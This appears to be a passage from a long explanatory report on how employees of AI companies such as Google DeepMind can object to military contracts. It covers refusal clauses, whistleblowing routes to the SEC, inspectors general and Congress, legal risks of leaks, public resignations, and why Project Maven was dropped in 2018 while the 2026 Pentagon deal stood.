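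British law lets medical staff refuse on grounds of conscience to participate in an abortion, but in 2014 the Supreme Court decided that this covers only hands-on involvement. Two midwives who supervised a labour ward could not refuse to delegate or oversee the work. Courts might read a clause that let DeepMind staff refuse to "participate" in military projects just as narrowly, in which case it would protect very few researchers. The agreement would have to state whether it covers general research, testing and supervising others.

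It would need several other terms:

- **Information.** Employees cannot refuse military work that they do not know about. Managers would have to disclose the customer and the intended use before assigning someone, including on classified projects, at least in outline.
- **A standard of belief.** An employee should have to show a sincere objection, not prove that the project is unlawful or harmful. Otherwise the right would fail in exactly the cases that concern lawful contracts.
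- **Other work.** The company would have to offer a different assignment at the same pay and grade, and not hold the refusal against the employee in performance reviews or promotions.
- **A quick decision.** Someone independent of the project should settle disputes within days, and the employee should not have to do the work meanwhile.
- **Individual enforcement.** The clause should form part of each employee's contract.

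British collective agreements are usually not legally binding between union and employer, and an employee can enforce a clause only if it has become part of their own contract. In *Malone v British Airways* (2010), a collective agreement set minimum numbers of cabin crew for each flight. The Court of Appeal ruled that individual crew members could not enforce it, because a few of them could then have stopped a flight, with disastrous results for the airline. Google could make the same argument against a clause that let a handful of specialists halt a defence project. The unions' best answer would be a sentence in the agreement stating that individual employees can enforce the clause.

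A right to refuse an assignment would protect the person who uses it but might not affect the contract. If 5 of 40 qualified engineers refuse, the company can give the work to the other 35. If 35 refuse, the company may have to delay the project or recruit people for it, and executives would have reason to ask about likely refusals before they sign a contract.

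## Reporting to regulators, inspectors and legislators

An employee whose concern is not resolved inside the company can take it to a public authority. Most authorities enforce particular laws, so they can investigate a false statement or an invented test result but cannot order a company to drop a lawful customer. Legislators can change the law or refuse to fund a programme, but they do not have to act on what an employee tells them.

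### Who can receive a report

| Recipient | What it can act on | Confidentiality | Reward | Time to a result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC | Breaches of securities law, including false statements to investors | Strong, with exceptions; accepts anonymous reports | 10–30% of the money collected, if penalties exceed $1 million | No deadline; can take years |
| Pentagon's inspector general | Fraud, waste, abuse and danger in Pentagon programmes | Accepts anonymous reports; may have to reveal a name during an investigation | None, but a False Claims Act lawsuit can pay 15–30% | No deadline for the concern itself; 180 days for a retaliation complaint, which can be extended |
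| Members of Congress | Anything, including lawful policy | Depends on what the office promises | None | Depends on political interest |
| California's attorney general | Breaches of SB 53 and other state laws | Staff reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests | None | No deadline |
| EU AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act by developers of general-purpose models | Encrypted tool that accepts anonymous reports | None | Updates through the tool; no fixed date |
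| UK prescribed persons | The subjects assigned to each body | Usual, but not guaranteed | Normally none | No general deadline |

The Pentagon's inspector general runs a hotline that contractors' staff can use. A useful report names the contract, the rule and the evidence, for example a test the contract required but the company skipped. The inspector general can audit a programme, recommend changes or refer a suspected crime to prosecutors, but cannot cancel a contract. The office's independence is also limited. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later found dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

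An employee with evidence that the company defrauded the Pentagon can also sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. The employee's lawyer files the complaint under seal, so the court keeps it secret, and gives the evidence to the Justice Department. The employee receives 15 to 25 percent of the money if the department takes over the case and wins, or 25 to 30 percent if the employee wins without the department. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and courts often extend it for years. The employee may not discuss the lawsuit while it is sealed. Anyone who also wants to sign an open letter about the same facts should ask the lawyer first.

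Congress is the best place to take an objection to a lawful contract. Its armed services committees write the annual defence bill, which could limit how the Pentagon uses AI regardless of what its contracts allow. Committees can also hold hearings and demand documents, while a member acting alone can do little more than ask questions. An employee should agree on confidentiality with a congressional office before giving their name, because no general law requires the office to keep it secret.

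Employees who cooperate anonymously with Congress may still risk dismissal. In a letter that Senator Grassley's office published, lawyers for two Meta employees alleged that the company had dismissed the two after they helped the office and the Senate Judiciary Committee. The employees' concern was about child safety rather than a contract, and the letter gives only their side.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. From 2027, the office must also publish a yearly summary of staff reports that leaves out names. The attorney general can also enforce the state's laws against deceptive business practices, which may cover false assurances that SB 53 does not cover.

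The EU AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened its reporting tool in November 2025. People can submit reports in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. In a dispute over a military sale, the tool helps only if the model's European commercial version also breaks the AI Act.

The British government publishes a list of prescribed persons, the bodies to which workers can report concerns about particular subjects. A DeepMind researcher could report illegal profiling to the data protection regulator, or misuse of public money to the head of the National Audit Office. Members of Parliament are also on the list and can receive reports on any subject that another listed body covers. None of the listed bodies is responsible for deciding whether a lawful military sale is right. A worker who reports to a prescribed person must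 reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, a stricter condition than for a report to the employer.

### The route for classified information

An employee must not put classified information into the SEC's online form, the EU's tool or an email to a senator's ordinary address. Under the US Espionage Act, anyone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it can go to prison for up to ten years. Good intentions are not a defence. Information also stays classified after a newspaper reports it, so an engineer who confirms a leaked classified contract term to a regulator may also be committing a crime.

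The Pentagon's hotline accepts classified complaints over the government's secure networks. An engineer without access to those networks can contact the hotline by ordinary means, say only that the complaint involves classified information, and ask how to submit it.

A separate procedure covers staff and contractors of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, who want to inform Congress:

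1. The employee reports an "urgent concern" to the Pentagon's inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report seems credible, and if so sends it to the Secretary of Defense.
3. The Secretary has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find the report credible or does not pass it on accurately, the employee can approach the committees directly. The employee must first give notice through the inspector general and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

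An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or a violation of law in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. An engineer could therefore report that an agency was using the company's model to break surveillance law, but could not use the procedure to argue that the law permits too much, which many of the employees who objected in 2026 believed.

Britain is at least as strict. Under the Official Secrets Act, a government contractor's employee needs official authorisation to disclose protected information, even to MPs, although they are on the list of prescribed persons.

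### Filing with the SEC

The SEC can act only on possible violations of federal securities law. But its *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) lists false or misleading statements about a company among the conduct the SEC wants reported, and AI companies make many public statements about what they will not do.

Employees can submit a tip to the SEC online or on a paper form. To qualify for an award, they must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true. They can remain anonymous, but can then receive an award only if they file through a lawyer. The SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* advises people who give their names to answer "yes" when the form asks about the whistleblower programme, even if they do not want money, because this gives them additional confidentiality. The agency may still have to produce documents in court that identify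 them.

The information must also be original. An employee who sends the SEC a news article about a Pentagon contract and a link to the company's principles has told it nothing new. An internal document showing that managers knew the contract conflicted with the principles would be much more useful. An employee who reports inside the company first can still qualify for an award by going to the SEC within 120 days of the internal report.

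Few reports lead to a payment. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, including about 12,000 from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It made awards to 48 people, totalling more than $60 million. Excluding the tips from those two people, that is roughly one award for every 300 tips, although most awards are for tips from earlier years. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million the following year. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions that year, 113 of which followed from earlier convictions or orders (SEC, 2026).

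The process can take years. InvestmentNews' *Lawsuit accuses SEC, ex-chair Clayton of denying whistleblower award* describes a man who, by his own account, gave the SEC information about Goldman Sachs by June 2017. The bank settled with the authorities in October 2020, the SEC refused him an award, and he sued. His case is not typical, but a contract could easily expire before an investigation into it ends.

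Regulators may pay more attention to a complaint about AI than to most others. The law firm Debevoise, which advises companies, wrote in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (March 2026) that regulators were still prioritizing AI-related conduct despite a fall in enforcement.

### The complaint about Google and an Israeli contractor

In August 2025 a former Google employee filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's work for CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint describes as a contractor of the Israeli military. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) is based on the complaint and the internal documents attached to it.

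According to those documents, Google's cloud division received a support request in July 2024 from someone using an Israeli military email address. The sender's name matched that of a CloudEx employee. The sender wanted Gemini to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and after several messages the sender said the problem had resolved itself. The complaint links the work to the war in Gaza but cites no specific evidence for this.

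Google's AI principles at the time ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, and the company had included these principles in federal filings. The former employee therefore alleged that Google had misled investors and regulators by doing work that contradicted the principles.

Google denied breaching the principles. It said it had given standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any meaningful use. The Post found that Google's video service charged 15 cents a minute for tracking objects after 1,000 free minutes, so $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage beyond the free allowance. That is very little for an army but enough to test a surveillance tool, though the price is only a rough guide because the support request concerned Gemini rather than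 the video service. The principles, as the Post describes them, also made no exception for small customers.

The SEC declined to comment, and no outcome appears to have become public by early December 2026. Neither fact is much evidence of how strong the complaint is, since the agency generally does not reveal whether it is investigating.

### From a moral objection to a claim about investors

The former employee told the Post that Google's ethics reviews were normally robust, but that "the opposite was true" for Israel and Gaza. The SEC has no power to judge that complaint. To give it something it could investigate, the employee had to change what the complaint was about:

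| | Objection to the work | Claim to the SEC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who suffers | People whom the military watches or attacks | Investors |
| What the company did wrong | It helped the military analyse footage | It told investors it would not do such work |
| What the employee must prove | That the work was harmful | That the statement was false and mattered to investors |
| What would put it right | Ending the work | A penalty or an accurate statement |

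In 2021 a whistleblower who objected to the pay of Google's temporary workers told the SEC that the company had failed to disclose the legal and financial liabilities it could face abroad, according to The Verge Today's *Google pay disparity temp workers underpaid sec whistleblower*.

The hardest part of the claim about Google is showing that the statement mattered to investors. An account worth a few hundred dollars a month is financially trivial to a company with hundreds of billions in annual revenue. The former employee's best argument is probably that investors cared about the policy itself, because breaking it could provoke staff protests and damage Google's reputation. Google can reply that one support request was too minor to do either.

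Even a successful claim might not stop the work. Google removed the two pledges from its principles in February 2025, so similar work after that date would not contradict them. Companies can be punished under securities laws for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. A claim could therefore lead a company to drop the restrictions the employee wants it to keep, although it would have to explain the change to its staff and customers.

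### What 30 earlier cases suggest

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined who reports wrongdoing and why. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to record details such as why the person reported and what happened to them.

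- **Motive.** At least 87 percent seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge.
- **Money.** Financial motives played a part in 27 percent of cases, and may have been the only motive in one. But only four people used a procedure that could have paid them, so the cases say little about how well rewards work. Beri and Baker rely mainly on experiments by other researchers when they recommend rewards.
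- **Anonymity.** Only four people, or 13 percent, sought it. Two of them later had their identities exposed.
- **Recipients.** Half went outside the organisation with their first report, and at least 83 percent with their last.
- **Consequences.** Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and 43 to 57 percent suffered harm to their careers.

Beri and Baker also recommend that any future AI whistleblower office advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. They had the impression that whistleblowers were often too distressed to make good decisions. The recommendation is sensible, but they did not compare people who received advice with people who did not.

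The way the researchers chose the cases limits what the figures can show. They acknowledge that a list of well-known whistleblowers will contain few people who stayed anonymous, because such people rarely become famous. The sample is also small, so even if the lists were representative, four cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 31 percent.

The study includes only people whose reports eventually succeeded, so it cannot show how often reporting works or whether anonymity improves the odds. It also cannot show how an agency would treat an objection to a lawful sale, because its subjects exposed wrongdoing such as fraud and safety violations. To answer those questions, researchers would need an agency's records of the tips it rejected, including those it rejected because nobody had broken a law.

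## Leaks to the press and public resignations

Employees who cannot change a contract from inside the company, and have no violation to report to a regulator, can still try to make the public care about it. Some give a journalist information that the company wants to keep secret, usually hoping to stay anonymous and keep their jobs. Others resign and publicly explain why under their own names.

### Why employees leak

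Companies rarely publish their government contracts, so staff may need a leaked document to check what managers tell them. In 2024 Time magazine reported that Google had a direct contract with Israel's defence ministry. Google workers then wrote in The Nation that "our executives have blatantly lied to us". Breese quotes Google's public position that its work with Israel was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". The contract did not prove that statement false, because a defence ministry can also use cloud services for payroll, but it gave staff something specific to ask their managers about.

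Press coverage can also lead a company to respond when employees' own efforts have not. Google defended its Pentagon deal to staff only after reporters had revealed it. Microsoft employees had protested against the company's Israeli military contracts for more than a year before a newspaper investigation appeared in August 2025. Nine days later, the company announced an outside review.

An employee can talk to a journalist without leaking. In April 2026, while Sofia Liguori was a research engineer at Google DeepMind, she told Bloomberg that the company's assurances were "all left very broad," according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. She gave her opinion of the company's response without disclosing contract terms. Even so, many employers forbid staff to speak to the press without permission.

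### Three disclosures compared

| Disclosure | What came out | Source | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Project Nimbus, July 2022 and October 2025 | The AI tools available to Israeli ministries, then secret contract terms | A training portal, then Israeli government documents | No known change to the contract |
| Microsoft's cloud, August 2025 | Storage of Palestinians' phone calls by an Israeli intelligence unit | Internal documents and unnamed people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence | Microsoft withdrew some services from the unit |
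| Google's Pentagon deal, April 2026 | The signing of the deal and some of its terms | Unnamed | Google defended the deal and kept it |

In July 2022 The Intercept published training materials for users of Project Nimbus, the cloud contract that Google and Amazon have with Israel. According to Democracy Now!, the materials described facial detection, automated image categorisation, object tracking and "sentiment analysis", which purportedly assesses emotion in pictures, speech and writing. Breese calls these materials leaked, but The Intercept wrote that it had obtained them through a publicly accessible portal, so possibly no employee broke a rule.

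In October 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported on Israeli finance ministry documents that revealed more about the contract. According to the documents, Google or Amazon had to send Israel a payment if a foreign authority obtained Israeli data and forbade the company to tell Israel. The amount was based on the foreign country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

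Microsoft's case had the clearest result. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence so far that its technology had helped to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that a new review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. The company disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

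Smith also credited The Guardian, whose reporters had sources with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. Because of its privacy commitments, Microsoft had not looked at the customer's data. An engineer's internal complaint might not have contained the sources' information either. The leak ended Microsoft's part in storing the calls, but it may not have ended the surveillance. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept its other work for the Israeli military.

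In April 2026, employees learned the main terms of Google's Pentagon deal from a report in The Information. Its sources could have been Google employees, government officials or someone else with access to the terms. The report helped critics examine the wording and gave several people a reason to resign, but Google did not change the contract.

The results probably differed largely because the companies had agreed to different terms. Microsoft's standard terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, so the reporters had in effect described a violation, and Microsoft was free to enforce its terms. Breese writes that the Nimbus contract stopped Google and Amazon from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google's Pentagon contract also gave it no right to block a lawful use. Publicity could embarrass Google in both cases, but its executives would have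 had to renegotiate or break a contract to do what Microsoft did under its existing terms.

Nobody appears to have publicly identified the sources of any of these disclosures. This is only weak evidence that leaking is safe, because some of the sources did not work for the companies, and a company that dismisses a suspected leaker has little reason to announce it.

### What a leaker risks in law

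An employee who leaks to the press will most likely be dismissed. In February 2025 Meta said it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. An employer can also sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement and ask a court to forbid further disclosures. If a leaked document contains a trade secret, such as a secret price or technical design, the employer may also have a trade secret claim. Criminal trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison in the United States, but prosecutors must prove that the employee intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically. That fits an employee who sells documents to a competitor much better than one who gives them to a reporter.

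Leaking classified information is far more dangerous for the employee. Daniel Hale, who had worked for a defence contractor, gave a reporter classified documents about American drone strikes. He said he had acted out of conscience. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison under the Espionage Act. An AI company employee who leaked the classified part of a Pentagon contract could face the same charge.

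The journalist usually runs much less risk than the employee. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he had not taken part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. A newspaper may therefore be free to publish a contract that an employee had no right to hand over, but the employee remains liable for the leak.

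British law protects some disclosures to the press. For an ordinary disclosure to a journalist, a worker whose information is of a kind that the Employment Rights Act covers must also:

- reasonably believe that the information is substantially true
- not act for personal gain
- have already told the employer or a prescribed regulator, or reasonably fear retaliation for doing so, or reasonably fear that the employer would destroy evidence when no prescribed regulator covers the subject
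- act reasonably in all the circumstances, including the choice of recipient

The Act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures. A DeepMind researcher who had test results showing a danger to civilians that managers had ignored might meet them. A researcher who leaked a lawful contract only because the public ought to know about it probably would not.

### The case against leaking

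Colleagues share drafts and doubts because they expect them to stay private. During his campaign inside DeepMind, Alex Turner refused to speak to reporters even off the record, partly out of fairness to people like Jeff Dean, who might have been less willing to have lunch with him if he had expected the press to report it. Managers have a duty of trust too, and senior managers who assure staff that a deal will not happen, then let them learn from the press that it has, have less right to expect discretion from their employees.

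Leaked documents can also mislead readers because they are incomplete. The 2022 Nimbus materials listed the tools that Israeli ministries could use, but did not show what anyone had done with them. Breese writes that the defence ministry has used "these tools" to identify and surveil Palestinians, citing The New York Times among others. The Times' 2024 article is evidence about a Google product but not about Nimbus, because it described soldiers using Google Photos, a consumer service, alongside another company's facial recognition software. A company can correct such errors by publishing the relevant documents. If it refuses, its complaint that critics have seen only part of the contract is less persuasive.

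The security risk of a leak depends on what it reveals. An adversary learns very little from the phrase "any lawful governmental purpose", but a description of a classified system, or of the inputs that make its safeguards fail, could help someone attack it. The same contract file might contain both, and an employee who has not worked on the system may be unable to tell which details are sensitive. This is a strong reason not to hand over whole files.

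Leaks can also make companies more secretive. Nolan reported that Google closed internal mailing lists after the 2018 protests, though it is hard to know how much leaks contributed, because Google also had reason to make organising harder. If managers respond to a leak by telling fewer people about the next contract, colleagues lose the chance to object before the company signs.

These objections to leaking are weakest when the document contradicts a specific company statement, the employee has already asked for a correction, and the information exposes no one to attack. A leak that only confirms an expected deal achieves less, though staff may still learn from it what they are working on.

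### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023 with a background in theoretical physics and in training AI systems for video games. She told Breese that she knew "nothing" about Project Nimbus at the time. She worked in London on a team that looked for beneficial uses of AI, work she now calls "building the nice face of the devil". Her own project aimed to help the electricity grid waste less energy and cut carbon emissions.

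She learned more about Nimbus while on maternity leave with her first child, as she followed the war in Gaza. Shortly after returning in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues and urged them to act. Many of them were also mothers, and she described what it was like to become one while watching children die in the war. "How can we do AI for good, and not even talk about Project Nimbus?" she asked.

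Liguori asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles about it in internal channels. By her account, posts containing the word "genocide" disappeared, and the reason given was a policy against "aggressive language". A company may reasonably moderate heated arguments between staff, but a manager could have set rules for the discussion at the meeting Liguori requested. After the refusal, she had nowhere obvious to take the subject.

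In April 2026, a Google DeepMind engineer signed the staff letter asking Sundar Pichai to reject classified work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became known, using sick leave and holiday. She told Breese that fighting from the inside had value, but that the mental toll had become too great. She had reached "a level of disgust" with the company that made staying impossible.

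Liguori officially resigned on 20 October, almost six months after the deal. In a letter to colleagues, which she also posted online, she urged them to "stay human". Her objection had grown beyond the two contracts. She no longer believed that DeepMind's technology would have "a net positive impact on society", and thought racing to deploy AI agents under present conditions would do harm. Biddle contrasts her with the researchers who had recently quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity, because she left over what her employer was already doing.

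She spoke publicly despite DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticising the company. Breese (2026), in *'Nice face of the devil'*, credits her resignation for Google's later assurance that it would not enforce the ban against former staff. Her resignation probably helped, but in the same few weeks other employees had protested and The Washington Post had reported on the clause. Google made no comparable concession on its Nimbus or Pentagon contracts. It could easily soften a rule about former employees, whereas changing either contract would have meant confronting a government.

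Ariel Koren, a marketing manager, resigned publicly over Nimbus before Liguori did. She left Google in August 2022 and accused it of silencing employees who supported Palestinians. Fortune (2022) reported that her farewell letter also criticised an internal group for Jewish staff, saying its members complained to human resources about workers like her. Google had denied retaliating against her. The contract was still in force when Liguori resigned four years later.

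### Other resignations over military contracts

| Person | Role | When | Main stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Head of hardware and robotics, OpenAI | March 2026, within 11 days of OpenAI's deal | OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | 9 June 2026, six weeks after the reports of Google's deal | Google had accepted no binding limits |
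| René Mayrhofer | Director for Android platform security, Google | Announced in June 2026, with notice until August | He would not work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, Google DeepMind | 20 October 2026 | Google's military contracts with the US and Israel |

Kalinowski made the narrowest criticism. According to Nolan, she said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint was about how OpenAI reached its decision, so even someone who favours military work could agree with it. Outsiders could also check the complaint easily because OpenAI made the deal quickly.

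Mayrhofer objected to military work more generally. "I am a pacifist," he wrote, adding that he had long ago decided not to work for militaries fighting offensive wars, according to Business Today. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports that he also criticised Google's retreat from earlier environmental and ethical commitments. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that he considered his decision "unavoidable". Better contract terms might have kept Turner at Google for longer, but they would probably not have satisfied Mayrhofer.

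Turner had spent months trying to stop the deal. On his last day he used an internal channel to challenge Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who had said that the company's principles had not changed. Hassabis had co-written the February 2025 announcement that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. Turner writes that many colleagues expressed disappointment. He did not move to a competitor and was unemployed when he published his account, which makes it harder to dismiss his stated reason for leaving as cover for a better offer.

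Only a rough count of such departures is possible. In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the Pentagon deal, but it gave no number. Earlier that summer, Turner knew of only one besides himself, Mayrhofer. Business Today wrote in June that the DeepMind scientist Andreas Kirsch had cited a similar reason for leaving, but Turner later described Kirsch as a current employee. Others may have left without explaining why, and some who cited the contract may also have had other reasons.

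Jeff Dean's departure should not be added to the list, because no public evidence connects it to the contract. He left in August to found a startup with three other senior Google AI researchers. Turner welcomed his exit as honouring the pledge that Dean had signed in 2018, and it did end his work for a company that had accepted the Pentagon's terms. But Dean left more than three months after the deal and did not publicly object to it, so his departure gave Google no clear reason to think that it had lost its chief scientist because of the contract.

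All four people in the table resigned after their company had signed the contract. This was too late to influence the original terms, but they could still warn the public and future recruits. Resigning can also weaken an employee's legal position. In Britain, someone who resigns can usually claim unfair dismissal only by showing that they left because the employer seriously breached their employment contract.

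### Whether to stay or leave

Hassabis is the best-known example of someone who stayed to keep influence. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he says, the agreement barred the use of its technology for military or intelligence purposes. He later put more faith in having a seat "at the table", as Turner quotes him. An insider can improve a contract in ways that outsiders never see, and executives may accept worse terms if they consult nobody who has doubts.

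Turner questions whether insiders have any influence, asking "What steering?" The Pentagon deal was perhaps the clearest test of influence that Google's AI staff would ever face, and the reported terms contain no binding concession to those who objected. If insiders could not win one then, he sees little reason to expect that they will later. He admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but nobody outside the negotiations can check this, which is a weakness of influence that leaves no record.

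Influence that depends on one person can also disappear. In August, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Axios reported that some DeepMind employees saw the reorganisation as a further loss of influence for the laboratory. Rules in a contract or company policy can change too, but only if someone rewrites them, and staff can then compare the new version with the old one.

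Turner's second argument concerns the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which Dean, Hassabis and other senior employees signed. He argues that if they stay while the company sells AI to a military that wants such weapons, governments and employers will learn that they can ignore the next promise. In his view, a signatory's honest choices are to explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold to it, or quit.

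A pledge to resign can lose its force if employees don't follow through. Suppose losing a group of researchers would cost a company $100 million, and refusing a customer's terms would cost $30 million. If executives think there is a 50 percent chance that the group will leave, the expected loss from signing is $50 million, so refusing costs less. But if the researchers stayed the last time the company crossed their red line, executives might put the chance at 10 percent. That lowers the expected loss to $10 million, so they sign. These figures are invented, and a company may fear the government's reaction more than either cost.

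The argument is strongest against people who made a specific public promise and stay silent after their company appears to break it, but most employees never signed the 2018 pledge. An engineer who works on preventing dangerous model failures may also do more good by staying, even without any say over contracts. DeepMind's union organisers also lose a vote and a potential striker whenever a supporter leaves.

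Staying for influence is easier to defend if the employee can name a decision they still hope to affect and has decided what would make them leave. For example, a researcher might stay until the company decides whether to let independent reviewers examine its classified contracts, and leave if it refuses. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder to put off leaving each time the company disappoints them. Some people will leave even if they could have had more influence by staying. Turner and Liguori both reached a point where they could no longer do the work.

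## When employee pressure has changed a contract

Google's employees have twice tried to stop the company from supplying AI to the Pentagon. In 2018 Google gave up a contract after employees protested, but in 2026 it signed a broader one and kept it. OpenAI changed some terms of its Pentagon deal within days of signing. In each case, people other than employees also objected.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone footage faster, using software that recognises objects and people. Google won a contract that September and tried to conceal it by working through another company, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018). Google's executives played the work down as worth only $9 million, but Google expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

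Many employees learned of Google's Pentagon AI project in late February 2018, and the press revealed it in March. In a letter to Sundar Pichai, staff wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (The Washington Times, 2018). By 4 April more than 3,100 people had signed, including dozens of senior engineers, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. Firstpost later reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations.

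Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review, and that the military could use the same open-source code without Google's help. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, hosted debates with speakers for and against the project, but these did not satisfy everyone. Gizmodo (2018) reported that some of the employees who resigned in May objected to military work, while others mainly felt that executives had stopped listening.

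On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). That backlash included critical press coverage and a letter from more than 700 academics, as well as the employees' protest. Employees had contributed to the press coverage by leaking information about Maven before they signed their own letter, according to a study summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). This makes their influence hard to separate from the media's.

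Despite the protest, Google continued the work until the contract expired. Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers, then took it over.

### Google's AI principles and their revision

On 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement, Google published principles for its use of AI. It promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. It also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

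The weapons ban was narrower than the one employees had requested. It covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury. Google described Maven as a tool for flagging images, so it could have argued that the principles allowed a similar contract. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai also did not explain how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

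The principles still had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would comply with its principles. It also said it lacked government certifications for part of the work, so the principles may not have been the deciding reason.

Google later rebuilt its defence business. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and in February 2025 it removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI development. They said the company would assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks".

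The 2018 principles, which staff pressure had helped to produce, contained almost the same test alongside the bans. Less than seven years later, the revision deleted the bans, which employees could have quoted against a particular contract. The remaining test relies on executives' judgement.

### Why the result was different in 2026

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified deal, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
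| Signatures | More than 4,600 | About 1,000 a week after signing |
| Share of staff | About 5% of 85,000 | About 0.6% of 180,000 |
| Known resignations | At least 13 | A few |
| What Google supplied | Help with analysing drone images | Access to its general-purpose models |
| When staff could object | A year before the contract ended | Mostly before the signing, without knowing the date |
| Result | Google did not renew | Google kept the contract |

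Several explanations for the difference are plausible, and some had been predicted. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Belfield reviewed activism between 2013 and 2019 and attributed its successes to a shared culture and to companies' need for scarce AI specialists. Belfield warned that employees could lose bargaining power if the supply of specialists grew faster than demand, or if the work came to require less skill.

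A weaker job market may help explain why a much smaller share of staff signed in 2026. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position, and that companies thought AI might replace engineers. Google was still offering large bonuses to keep the most sought-after researchers, so the job market explains less about them. They had bargaining power, but few are known to have used it against the contract.

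The internal forums that Google closed after Maven would probably have brought the 2026 letter more signatures. But Google signed the deal within hours of receiving the letter, so a longer list might not have changed the decision. In 2018 staff had a year before the contract ended, and executives could give way by not renewing it. In 2026 executives would have had to refuse the deal just before signing it or break it just afterward.

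In 2026, Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms. The Pentagon had other suppliers in 2018 too, as Palantir's takeover of Maven shows, but by 2026 signing had become normal among Google's closest competitors. Google therefore had less reason to fear that customers or recruits would single it out.

Government pressure is probably the best explanation of why Google did not refuse outright in 2026. Google lost one contract when it refused Maven, but by 2026 it had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from much of its business for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Government pressure does not explain why Google had dropped its bans a year earlier, or why it accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, which faced the same government.

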